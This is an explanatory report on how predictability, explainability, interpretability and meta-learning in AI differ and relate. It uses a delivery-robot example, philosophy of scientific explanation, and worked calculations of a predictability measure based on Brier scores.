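# Predictability, Explainability and Interpretability in AI: What Each Promises and How They Relate

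## Four aims for AI systems and what each asks

Predictability, explainability, interpretability and meta-learning are four aims in the study of artificial intelligence (AI). Predictability concerns whether a system will succeed, explainability why it acted as it did, interpretability how it works inside, and meta-learning which system or method suits a new job. The aims overlap, researchers often use their names loosely, and a system can meet one aim while falling well short of another. These questions are hard in large part because most of the systems at issue use machine learning, in which a program acquires its behaviour by fitting itself to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

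A delivery robot sets out with a parcel and never reaches the address. Zhou, Casares and colleagues use this case to introduce their subject in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a journal paper of January 2026. Their key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure before the robot left. The customer, however, wants to know why the delivery failed. An engineer wants to know how the robot's software turns camera images into steering. The manager, who has several models of robot, wants to know which one to send to that district tomorrow.

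Each question corresponds to one of the four aims. **Predictability** is how well a stated kind of predictor can foresee a chosen outcome of using an AI system, such as success or safety. The predictor may be a person, the system itself or a separate statistical model. One of these may foresee a failure that another misses, so a claim of predictability is incomplete unless it specifies the predictor. For the robot, the answer might be a forecast, made at the depot, of a 40% chance of arrival given rain and a route with steps.

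**Explainable AI** covers methods for finding out why a system produced a particular output, usually after the event. For example, they might show that the robot stopped because its software classified a puddle as a hole. **Interpretable AI** covers models and methods that let people follow how inputs become outputs inside the system. Examples include a short list of readable rules for when the robot stops, or an account of which parts of its neural network respond to holes. Researchers call the search for accounts of the second kind mechanistic interpretability. **Meta-learning** means learning from results on earlier tasks which method or setting to use on a new one, as the manager does when she consults other districts' records.

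| Aim | Question about the robot | When people ask it | What the answer is about | Evidence | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Will this delivery succeed? | Before the run | The outcome | Past successes and failures, with the conditions known in advance | Dispatchers, users, anyone deciding whether to deploy |
| Explainable AI | Why did this delivery fail? | Usually after the run | One particular output | The inputs and output of that run, and tests of what would have changed it | Customers, investigators, people contesting a decision |
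| Interpretable AI | How do camera images become steering? | At any time | The mechanism | The model's own rules, parameters and internal activity | Engineers, auditors |
| Meta-learning | Which robot or setting should do the next job? | Before a new task, after many earlier ones | The choice of method | Results of several methods on earlier tasks | Developers, managers |

The timing column is slightly oversimplified. Zhou and colleagues allow for "reactive" predictors, which work after the system has produced an output but before anyone acts on it, such as a content filter that inspects a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. They call predictors that don't use the output "anticipative". Judging is easier when the output is available, but it requires using resources to run the system first, and for a robot already on the road the judgment may come too late.

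The debate over military AI had separated two of these demands some years earlier. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements: a system should do what people expect, and do so for intelligible reasons.

### Predicting what a system will do, and whether it will do it well

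"What people expect" can refer to a system's exact output or to measurable outcomes of using it. Suppose a firm asks a language model, a program that generates text, for a marketing speech. The firm doesn't need to know the wording in advance and may well want something surprising, but it does need to know whether the speech will keep to the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade the audience. Zhou and colleagues call these outcomes validity indicators. Correctness and safety are the obvious examples, but fairness, energy use or response time could also be used.

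An outcome is often easier to predict than the behaviour that leads to it. Predicting every movement of a self-driving car would require predicting the behaviour of the pedestrians and other drivers around it, and some of that behaviour is random, so more information would not make it predictable. Predicting whether the car will arrive safely requires much less detail. Zhou and colleagues describe this only as a tendency, because a sudden manoeuvre by another driver can still cause an accident on a journey that looked safe.

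Whether a system's output will be correct is sometimes harder to predict than the output itself, even when the system is simple and fully explained. Zhou and colleagues describe a classifier that is meant to send consumer complaints to one of five departments but always picks the same one, which is right for 15% of complaints. Its output is certain, but to predict which complaints it will route correctly, a forecaster must work out which ones belong in that department, which was the classifier's job. A forecaster who answered "wrong" every time would be right about 85% of complaints but would never identify a correctly routed one.

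Predicting success is therefore a separate task, and engineers can train a second model, called an **assessor**, to do it. The assessor learns from test records of the **base system**, which does the original job, and predicts whether that system will succeed on a given case. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) traces the idea to earlier work that proposed training an assessor on the base system's results on test data, meaning cases not used to train that system. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), an assessor takes in the features of a single task and gives a probability of success without running the base system.

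For the robot, engineers would collect records of past deliveries, including the information available at dispatch (the weather, the distance, the number of kerbs) and whether the parcel arrived. They would then fit a standard statistical classifier, the assessor, to those records. For each new parcel, the assessor would return a probability of arrival, and the dispatcher would turn down jobs whose probability fell below some threshold. The conditions under which the assessor predicts that the robot will work well enough make up the robot's **validity envelope**.

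This procedure does not show how the robot works. The assessor need not even use the same inputs as the robot, which steers by camera, while the assessor might use the weather report and the failures of other robots on the same street. The assessor may also be opaque. *Beyond the high score* (2025) lists as a key limitation that the most effective training algorithms for assessors, such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, do not by themselves show how the features influence the outcome. A dispatcher could therefore have an accurate forecast without knowing how the robot works or how the forecast was produced.

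### How advocates of predictability draw the boundaries

Zhou and colleagues compare the research area they call predictable AI with seven neighbouring fields, including the other three aims in the table above.

The journal version of the 2023 preprint *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes explainable AI from predictable AI by timing. Explainable AI looks for exactly what led to a decision and supplies justifications when things go wrong, whereas predictable AI works beforehand and does not need to run the system. The journal version also warns that language models can produce human-like explanations by imitation. Unfortunately, it omits the preprint's remark that explainable AI rarely deals in anything observable, which is arguably the more useful point. Anyone can check whether the parcel arrived, but checking whether the puddle was the cause takes an experiment, and sometimes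 there is no agreed experiment to run.

Interpretable AI, on their account, tries to connect a system's inputs to its outputs through a mechanism. Predictable AI builds a model about the system that maps inputs, possibly different from the system's own, directly to an indicator such as safety.

They write that meta-learning relies on average past performance, usually to find the best algorithm or settings for a new dataset. Predictable AI aims to forecast how a particular system will do on a particular case. The difference is small. If the manager sends whichever robot has the best record in similar districts, she is doing meta-learning. If she asks an assessor for each robot's chance of success with this parcel and sends the one most likely to succeed, she is still using past results to choose a method, but she is choosing case by case. Zhou and colleagues discuss this practice for language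 models under the name "routing", where a team sends each request to the cheapest model that an assessor expects to get it right.

Zhou and colleagues, who make this comparison, call for a "paradigm shift" in which predictability takes priority over performance. They hold that trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on predictability. The last author, José Hernández-Orallo, declares support from the Future of Life Institute, and an OpenAI grant to a research programme on predictable AI also funds his work. This background doesn't make the distinctions wrong, but it does seem to have shaped them, since the comparison presents each neighbouring field mainly as stopping short of prediction.

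This treatment is least fair to explainable AI. Some researchers judge explanations by whether they help people predict what a model will do. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes one definition on which an explanation describes a model's behaviour well enough for a user to evaluate, trust, predict or improve it. The literature on interpretability also discusses simulatability, the degree to which an observer can work out what a model will output for a given input. Zhou and colleagues themselves allow for a connection when they ask how predictors might reuse findings about a system from explainable and interpretable AI.

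### Rival meanings of "explainable" and "interpretable"

The boundaries are harder to maintain because the terms have no settled meanings. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list seventeen terms that authors often use interchangeably, including "transparency", "intelligibility" and "sensemaking". ISO, the international standards body, hasn't separated the two main terms either. Its specification on the subject (ISO, 2025) has both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title, and the summary describes methods for reaching stakeholders' "explainability objectives".

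Broniatowski, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wants to separate explainability from interpretability. He says an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, often so that someone can improve it, while an interpretation tells a user what the output means for the purpose at hand. In his example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's programming detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs a mechanic. He draws on research in experimental psychology showing that people differ in how much detail they can use, so he insists that designers ask for whom a result is explainable or interpretable.

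Computer scientists more often meet the distinction that Rudin (2018) drew in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* between interpretable models and explanations of black boxes. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The builders of an interpretable model constrain its form from the start so that people can understand it, for instance by limiting it to a few variables, though she doubts that one definition of interpretability can cover every field. She criticises the common use of "explanation" to mean a second model fitted afterwards to reproduce a black box's behaviour.

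Rudin objects to calling that second model an explanation. If it matched the original perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Even close agreement proves little about how the original works. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with. A second model could track those predictions fairly well using race, and a defendant could then be told that the prediction rests on race when the original never used it. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions".

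Broniatowski and Rudin nearly swap the meanings of "explanation" and "interpretability". Broniatowski calls an account of the mechanism an explanation. Rudin would look for that account in an interpretable model, and she warns that what the field calls an explanation may not describe the mechanism at all.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, as philosophers of science use the word, because adding complexity to an explanation makes it harder to understand but doesn't stop it being an explanation. Interpretation, in their account, is something a person does to one explanation to get another that is easier to understand. On this view, a complete record of every calculation behind the robot's stop would explain the stop, and the sentence about the puddle would interpret the record. Sokol and Flach instead reserve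 "explainable" for insights that lead a particular audience to understand, so they would consider the complete record only transparent.

From here on, the definitions stay close to Rudin's. "Explainable AI" means methods for finding out why a system produced a particular output, and "interpretable AI" means models or methods that let people follow a system's internal workings. Unlike in Rudin's usage, interpretability here includes the study of an already trained network's internal parts. Her objection is covered by a separate term, **faithfulness**, which means the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful to the model and still count as an explanation.

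### Predictable failure and reliability

Predictability also differs from reliability, and a high score for predictability does not show that a system works well. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, compiled definitions for a panel of experts on trust in autonomous systems. They link predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and reliability to the extent to which it fails, and they observe that failing could be predictable. For example, a robot that gets stuck at every staircase is useless on stairs but quite easy to plan around. Zhou and colleagues concede that a model that always fails is fully predictable.

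In a competing usage, predictability is part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with predictability covering whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. The paper measures this from the agent's stated confidence, for instance by checking whether tasks on which it reports 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the same dimension and equates it with calibration, the statistical term for this match between confidence and success rate.

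Under that definition, the predictor is always the agent. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence on everything and fails every task involving a database. Rabanser and colleagues would score it lower on predictability for those tasks, which is fair if users have only its confidence to go on. But an assessor with the test records could foresee each of those failures, so in the broader sense the agent is easy to predict. Rabanser and colleagues measure this regularity under consistency instead. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it fails every run or succeeds every run, and 0 if it succeeds in half of them.

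Rabanser and colleagues also point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one keeps failing on the same kinds of task and the other's failures follow no pattern. For example, two delivery robots may each lose one parcel in five. If the first loses parcels only on routes with steps, the depot can assign it to other routes and lose almost none. If the second loses parcels at random, the depot can only plan for the losses.

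## Philosophical arguments on predicting without explaining

The depot can keep its first robot off routes with steps even if nobody there knows why it fails on them. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether predicting a failure this way already amounts to explaining it. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the best-known argument that it does. Much of the later debate, including the debate about opaque AI, grew out of objections to their theory.

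### One form for explanation and prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. Their explanation combines particular conditions with general laws, and it can be set out as a short derivation:

- Condition: the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
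- Condition: someone puts it into hot water.
- Law: glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury considerably more than glass.
- Law: glass conducts heat poorly.
- Conclusion: the mercury first drops, then rises.

The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, so the mercury sinks. Once the heat gets through, the mercury expands by more than the glass did and climbs.

On this account, an explanation is sound only if the description of the event follows deductively from premises that are true, can be tested by observation, and include at least one general law that the deduction needs. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful").

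The four conditions don't depend on when someone constructs the argument. Someone who sees the mercury dip and then finds the premises is explaining it, while someone who starts with the premises and works out that the mercury will dip is predicting it. Hempel and Oppenheim regard this difference as merely pragmatic. They conclude that an explanation is incomplete if knowing its premises early enough would not have allowed someone to predict the event. Many everyday explanations fail this test. For example, "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" includes no law and too few conditions to predict the accident.

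*The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon's history of the debate, follows Hempel in splitting this symmetry thesis into two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and the second is that every scientific prediction could serve as an explanation. Predicting an AI system's success without explaining it requires only that the second claim be false.

### The barometer, the flagpole and the patient

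Salmon supposes, for the sake of argument, that a storm always follows a sharp drop in the reading of a working barometer. A sailor could then deduce from that law and today's reading that a storm is coming. The deduction meets all four conditions, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Similarly, mariners long before Newton could predict high water from the position and phase of the moon, but they had no explanation of it until he supplied the causal connection.

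In the flagpole example, which Salmon credits to Sylvain Bromberger, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. With the sun at 30°, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the pole's height explains why the shadow is that long. A surveyor can also rearrange the equation to h = s × tan θ and deduce the pole's height from the shadow, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the height. The example counts against the symmetry thesis only if "prediction" covers any inference from the known to the unknown, which is how Salmon reads it.

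The obvious fix is to require that an explanation cite causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that Hempel was unwilling to take causation as a basic notion. He and his allies hoped to analyse causes in terms of laws, but the flagpole example suggests that laws alone leave something out.

The sailor may not care about the causes, since the barometer gives good warning either way. They matter when someone interferes with the barometer, because jamming the needle doesn't stop the storm. More generally, according to the encyclopedia, the pattern of statistical dependence can be the same when B causes both A and C as when A causes B and B causes C. A forecaster who only observes A can use it to predict C in both cases, but changing A will change C only in the second.

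Michael Scriven argued against the other claim, that every explanation could have been a prediction. His example was paresis, a late form of syphilis that occurs only in people whose earlier infection went untreated. When a patient develops paresis, the untreated syphilis explains it. But only about 25% of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor asked beforehand whether that patient would develop it should have said no. Scriven also argued that evolutionary biology explains what has evolved without being able to predict what will evolve.

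Later writing on the historical sciences gives him some support. Cleland, in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, finds that scientists often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful predictions. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* describes evolutionary explanations as "retrodictions", which go from earlier conditions to something already observed and have the same form as explanations in physics except for tense. This account keeps Hempel's schema but doesn't require explanations to forecast future events.

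Salmon thinks the paresis case refutes less than Scriven supposed. If an explanation is a valid deduction, its premises would also have been enough to predict the event. But the case does count against Hempel's later theory of statistical explanation, which required the premises to make the event highly probable. Salmon's statistical relevance model dropped that requirement and counted factors that change an event's probability, even if the probability stays low. On that model, untreated syphilis can explain why one patient developed paresis and equally why another did not. Calling paresis unpredictable is also a bit strong. A doctor who gives each such patient a 25% chance is making a well-calibrated forecast that an insurer could use.

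The examples of the barometer and the tides are harder to dismiss. Hempel himself later left open whether every prediction is an explanation. Salmon doubts that predictions even need laws. He says that after trying several tasteless figs from one tree, he could reasonably warn a friend not to eat the next one. An assessor trained on a robot's past deliveries makes a similar inference from more data.

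### Two cultures in statistics

Statisticians came to the same distinction from practical work. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman describes nature as a box that turns input variables x into responses y. One culture of statisticians assumes a model of what happens inside the box, such as a linear equation plus random noise, estimates its parameters from data, and draws conclusions about nature from them. The other treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function of x that predicts y well, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought their commitment to it had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

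Breiman also argued that accurate prediction need not reveal a mechanism. If a researcher wants the best five explanatory variables out of thirty for a linear equation, there are about 140,000 possible sets. Many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well while implying that different variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about one event. The problem affects his opponents at least as much as his own side, because they drew explanations from a single well-fitting equation.

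David Cox, a leading figure in the first culture, replied in a comment published with the paper that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those that produced the data. One of his examples was the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. Held-out records cannot test that forecast directly, because nobody in them lived under the new policy.

Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) shows that the two goals can call for different models even when conditions stay the same. By explanatory modelling she means using data to test a causal theory, and by predictive modelling she means forecasting new observations. Her argument uses a standard breakdown of a model's expected squared error:

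expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise would remain even if the modeller knew the true relationship exactly. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance is how much the prediction would change from one sample to the next. A researcher testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, but a forecaster will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

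The delivery robot can show how a false model comes out ahead. Say that delivery time really does depend on both distance and the number of kerbs, with each kerb adding c minutes. The manager has n delivery records, in which kerbs and distance are uncorrelated, kerb counts have standard deviation s, and the noise in delivery times has standard deviation σ. Consider a route with k more kerbs than average. If she leaves kerbs out of the model, she adds c²k² to the expected squared error as bias. If she includes them, she must estimate c from noisy records, which adds σ²k²/(ns²) as variance. Leaving them out is better whenever

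c² < σ²/(ns²).

With c = 0.5 minutes, σ = 10 minutes and s = 2 kerbs, the two sides are equal at 100 records. With fewer records, she will on average forecast better using a model that omits a factor she knows to be real, while with more she will do better using the true model.

Shmueli notes that simplified models have the largest predictive advantage when data are noisy or scarce, the omitted effects are small, and the predictors are strongly correlated. Her argument shows that predictive accuracy is weak evidence that a model has the causes right. The best predictor may still be a true model, though, because more data will shrink the advantage of simplified ones.

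### Trusting opaque AI on its record

Some philosophers argue that even opaque networks have explanations. Erasmus and colleagues apply Hempel's schema to an image classifier. The network's weights and connections serve as law-like premises, the values of the input image serve as conditions, and the classification follows by calculation. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that a list of one network's weights is a set of particular facts, whereas Hempel required laws to be general. This objection seems right, but Páez's claim that nobody can verify the weights is harder to accept, since anyone who has the model's file can read them. In any case, the derivation amounts to running the network by hand. It gives the output but doesn't show whether the output is correct, which is usually what the user wants to know.

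Alex John London, a bioethicist, defends relying on AI systems whose workings nobody can follow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Theories of how treatments work have often misled doctors, so he puts more weight on careful tests of whether they work. He thinks diagnostic systems should be judged the same way, and that regulators should limit them to the specific tasks on which tests have shown they are accurate.

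The analogy is good, but it supports slightly less than it appears to. A randomised drug trial is an intervention, so it gives doctors evidence that the drug causes recovery, even if they don't know how. That is more than the sailor has with his barometer. Testing a classifier on stored scans shows only that its outputs match the recorded diagnoses. A closer parallel would be a trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, use the system and others don't. A drug's composition also stays the same across hospitals, whereas a classifier's inputs depend on scanners and record-keeping habits that hospitals change quite often.

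Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a more general defence in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper about computer simulations. Their **computational reliabilism** adapts an older theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is well grounded if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can know there is a tree outside without knowing any optics. In the same way, users can have good grounds for believing a simulation's results without being able to follow its calculations. Evidence of reliability comes from verification and validation, from checks that results hold up when assumptions vary, from the history of successes and failures, and from expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

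Critics reply that a track record supports trust only in conditions like those that produced it. In an example from Hempel that Salmon retells, John Jones takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection. Most people treated this way recover quickly, but if his strain resists penicillin, his chance of a quick recovery is close to zero. Both statistics are true, yet learning that one fact about him reverses the forecast. Hempel therefore required a statistical explanation to take into account any narrower group that the patient is known to belong to and in which the probability differs.

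A reliability figure for an AI system depends on the choice of group in the same way. A classifier that is right about 95% of all scans could be wrong about most scans from one new machine, and testers who never saw that machine's scans would have no reason to treat them separately. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, acknowledge the argument that extensive testing can partly stand in for understanding, but say it is unclear how to judge when the evidence is sufficient and varied enough. They cite "Clever Hans" predictions, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. A network can similarly do well by picking up a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the test data. There is also a mathematical proof that two models can agree on every test and differ afterwards.

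Asking for an explanation doesn't automatically solve this. Schuster and Boge also warn that several explanation methods may agree and all be wrong. An engineer who relies on an explanation to decide whether to trust a model at a new hospital has to test the explanation too.

Another reply is that reliability is most useful to someone who handles many cases, such as a bank, and less useful to the people its decisions affect. If a bank uses a system that is right 95% of the time and refuses a woman a loan, she can't tell from that figure whether her refusal was a mistake. She also can't tell from it what she could change or dispute, which is part of the case for a legal right to an explanation. The comparison with lithium is weaker here because a patient can normally decline the drug, while a loan applicant has no such choice about the bank's system.

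Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability can justify believing a medical system's result, but they concede that it does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and argues that even high accuracy and a clear explanation together are not enough for trust. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and people with different goals and different tolerance for risk may reasonably decide differently on the same evidence.

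### Predicting a win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, distinguishes predicting a result from predicting the behaviour that produces it in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A spectator expects Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, to beat a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. She can't predict his moves, and if she could, she could play as well as he does. Her belief is still testable, because it implies that the game will end in a position where Kasparov has won.

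In the same series of posts, Yudkowsky imagines replacing Kasparov with a player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the spectator would have assigned to Kasparov's moves. She is just as unsure about each move, but she would expect much worse play. Her uncertainty about the moves therefore doesn't determine how uncertain she should be about the result.

Chess federations make such forecasts routinely. In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

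1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. An advantage of 400 points gives about 0.91 per game. The ratings come entirely from past results, so the forecast involves no account of how either player thinks.

The spectator may instead reason that Kasparov wants to win and is better than his opponent at finding ways to do it, which is already a thin explanation. Scriven and Hempel disagreed over a similar case, in which a man's knee knocks a table and ink stains the carpet. Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, argued that explaining the stain by the knock tacitly relies on laws about knocks and spills. He said those laws may explain why there is a stain, but not its size or shape. The spectator's explanation likewise accounts for the win but not the individual moves.

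For ordinary games, a spectator's reasoning and the rating formula will give much the same answer. They differ if someone bribes the stronger player to lose. The formula still gives 0.91, but a spectator who hears of the bribe and reasons from what the player wants will change her forecast. Douglas gives explanation this sort of role in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. She treats explanations as tools that help people generate new predictions, without trying to revive the symmetry thesis.

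Prediction is possible without explanation. A sailor can predict storms with a barometer for years without being able to explain them. But if he carries the barometer up a mountain, the reading will fall because the air is thinner, whether or not a storm is coming. His predictions at sea don't show that this will happen, so he has to work out separately how far to trust the barometer in a new place.

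## A mathematical measure of predictability

A forecaster can be accurate in one setting and misleading in another, so any measure of predictability has to specify which cases it covers and what kind of forecaster it assumes. Zhou and colleagues include both in the definition in their journal article.

The measure starts with triples ⟨i, s, u⟩, where i is an instance, such as one journey or one request, s is the AI system and u is the user. An ecosystem, ℰ, is a probability distribution over these triples. Fixing s and u narrows the measure to one system serving one user.

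Each triple has a validity V, the outcome that someone wants to predict. In the simplest case, V is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and p is the true probability of success given i, s and u. **Expected validity**, 𝕍, is the average of V over the ecosystem, which is the success rate when outcomes are 0 or 1.

A predictor, p̂, gives its own probability of success for each triple, and a scoring rule S penalises it according to what then happens. Let F be a family of predictors whose training and running costs stay within some budget. **Unpredictability** is then

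ℚ(p, ℰ, F) = the minimum, over all p̂ in F, of the expected value of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v),

where v is the actual outcome. It is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family could reach. If ℚ is 0, some member of the family foresees every outcome with certainty.

The scoring rule must be "strictly proper", which means that a predictor minimises its expected penalty only by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score, (f − o)² for a forecast f and an outcome o, has this property. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score is

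p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The last term is zero when f = p, so the best possible score is p(1 − p). This is 0.21 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and 0.25 for a fair coin. Zhou and colleagues also allow log loss, but the formula printed in the journal has a sign error.

### Six cars with the same success rate

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the definition with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. Each succeeds on 62.5% of journeys, so a buyer couldn't tell them apart by success rate. Forecasting a 0.625 chance of success for every journey would score 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234 on any of the cars.

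Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and car B's depends on how foggy it is. A logistic function, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, can predict each car's success well from the one feature it depends on. The success of C and D depends on both features, so their unpredictability is high when the function uses one feature and lower when it uses both. No logistic function of the two features predicts E or F well. A more complex predictor might do better, if there is a pattern to find.

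A seventh car, invented for this report, shows how much the family can matter. Its routes are divided equally among four kinds: straight and clear, straight and foggy, winding and clear, and winding and foggy. Its software slows down only when fog and bends occur together. The car always arrives on straight, clear routes and on winding, foggy ones, but only 25% of the time on routes with just one hazard. Its overall success rate is again 62.5%.

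Knowing only that a route is foggy doesn't help, because half of the foggy routes are winding (100% success) and half are straight (25%), which averages 62.5%. The same is true of knowing only that a route is winding. The best linear function of the two features therefore forecasts 0.625 everywhere and scores 0.234. With the same car and the same information about its routes, a small decision tree that checks for fog and then for bends forecasts 1 on half the routes and 0.25 on the other half, for a score of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.1875 = 0.094.

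In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues note that some phenomena look unpredictable until someone finds a pattern with a new method or more effort. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had used a measure of the same form, the lowest expected log loss that any model in a chosen family can reach. Its example is a set of intercepted messages in code, which are useless to an analyst who can't break the code. In standard information theory, the messages are still highly informative about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decode them.

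Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family never raises the minimum. In practice, though, a larger family can produce a worse assessor when test records are scarce, as with the manager's kerb counts. ℚ is the best possible score within a family, and a trained assessor will usually do somewhat worse, so a poor score may reflect a badly trained assessor rather than an unpredictable system.

### Routing complaints

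The complaint router from the opening section shows how the measure scores a simple, fully explained system. Five departments receive 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of complaints. The table compares four routers by Brier score for two assessors, one that knows only these frequencies and one that can also recognise the right department for each complaint.

| Router | Success rate | Best score with frequencies only | Best score when the assessor recognises the right department |
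|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always picks the fourth department | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0 |

The always-right and always-wrong routers score 0 because a constant forecast of 1 or 0 is always correct. The random router has a one-in-five chance of being right on every complaint, so its score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Reading the complaint more carefully doesn't help, because the chance is the same whichever department is right, but an assessor that saw the router's choice before forecasting could do better. For the constant router, an assessor with only the frequencies should forecast 0.15 every time, which scores 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. If it can recognise complaints for the fourth department, it can forecast 1 for those and 0 for the rest.

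Zhou and colleagues' table uses a different measure, ℙ, defined as the probability that the best predictor in a family correctly anticipates whether the system will succeed. They give 0.20 for the random router and 0.70 for the constant one. Both figures are too low by that definition. A predictor that always predicts failure is correct 80% of the time for the random router and 85% for the constant one, and the best predictor must do at least as well.

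The 0.70 comes from assuming that 30% of the uncertainty in the task is irreducible and that this limits any predictor to 70% accuracy. That might limit how often someone can name the right department out of five, but it doesn't limit a yes-or-no forecast in the same way. The table itself gives the always-right and always-wrong routers a predictability of 1.00, above the supposed limit. If 30% of each department's complaints were too vague to place and the rest were clear, an assessor of the constant router could be right about every clear complaint and 85% of the vague ones, or 95.5% overall.

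Zhou and colleagues conclude that a "very simple and very explainable" system can still have failures that are hard to predict. This conclusion still holds after the correction, but in a weaker form. An assessor that knows the constant router's rule must still recognise the fourth department's complaints. Zhou and colleagues equate that task with the router's original job, which slightly overstates its difficulty, because separating one department's complaints from the rest is usually easier than sorting complaints among all five.

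Their example also understates how large the problem can be, because a router that nearly always fails is fairly easy to forecast. A router that always picks the first department is just as simple and is right 35% of the time, but an assessor given only the frequencies would score 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. If there were two equally busy departments and the router always picked the same one, the assessor would score 0.25, the same as for forecasting a fair coin.

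### Irreducible and reducible uncertainty

The random router's 0.16 and the constant router's 0.1275 come from different kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. A dictionary would settle the question about the word, but there is no similar source for the coin toss. Researchers call uncertainty from randomness aleatoric, or irreducible, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, or reducible.

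With the Brier score, unpredictability splits along these lines:

ℚ = average of p(1 − p) + lowest average of (p̂ − p)² within the family.

For linear forecasts of the seventh car, this gives 0.2344 = 0.0938 + 0.1406. The first term comes from randomness on routes with one hazard. The second term is reducible, but more journeys alone won't reduce it, because no linear function can represent the pattern.

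Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on how the cases are described. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely when a second is added. For example, the seventh car might turn out to arrive on one-hazard routes exactly where the lane markings are fresh. If the records included that feature, p would be 0 or 1 on every route and the apparent randomness would disappear.

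Some reducible uncertainty doesn't shrink when people collect more of the same kind of data they already have. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example that has two regions. In the region that supplies all the training data, every label is a fair coin flip. In the other, every label equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1. Even a million records from the first region reveal nothing about the hidden bit, although a single record from the second would reveal it.

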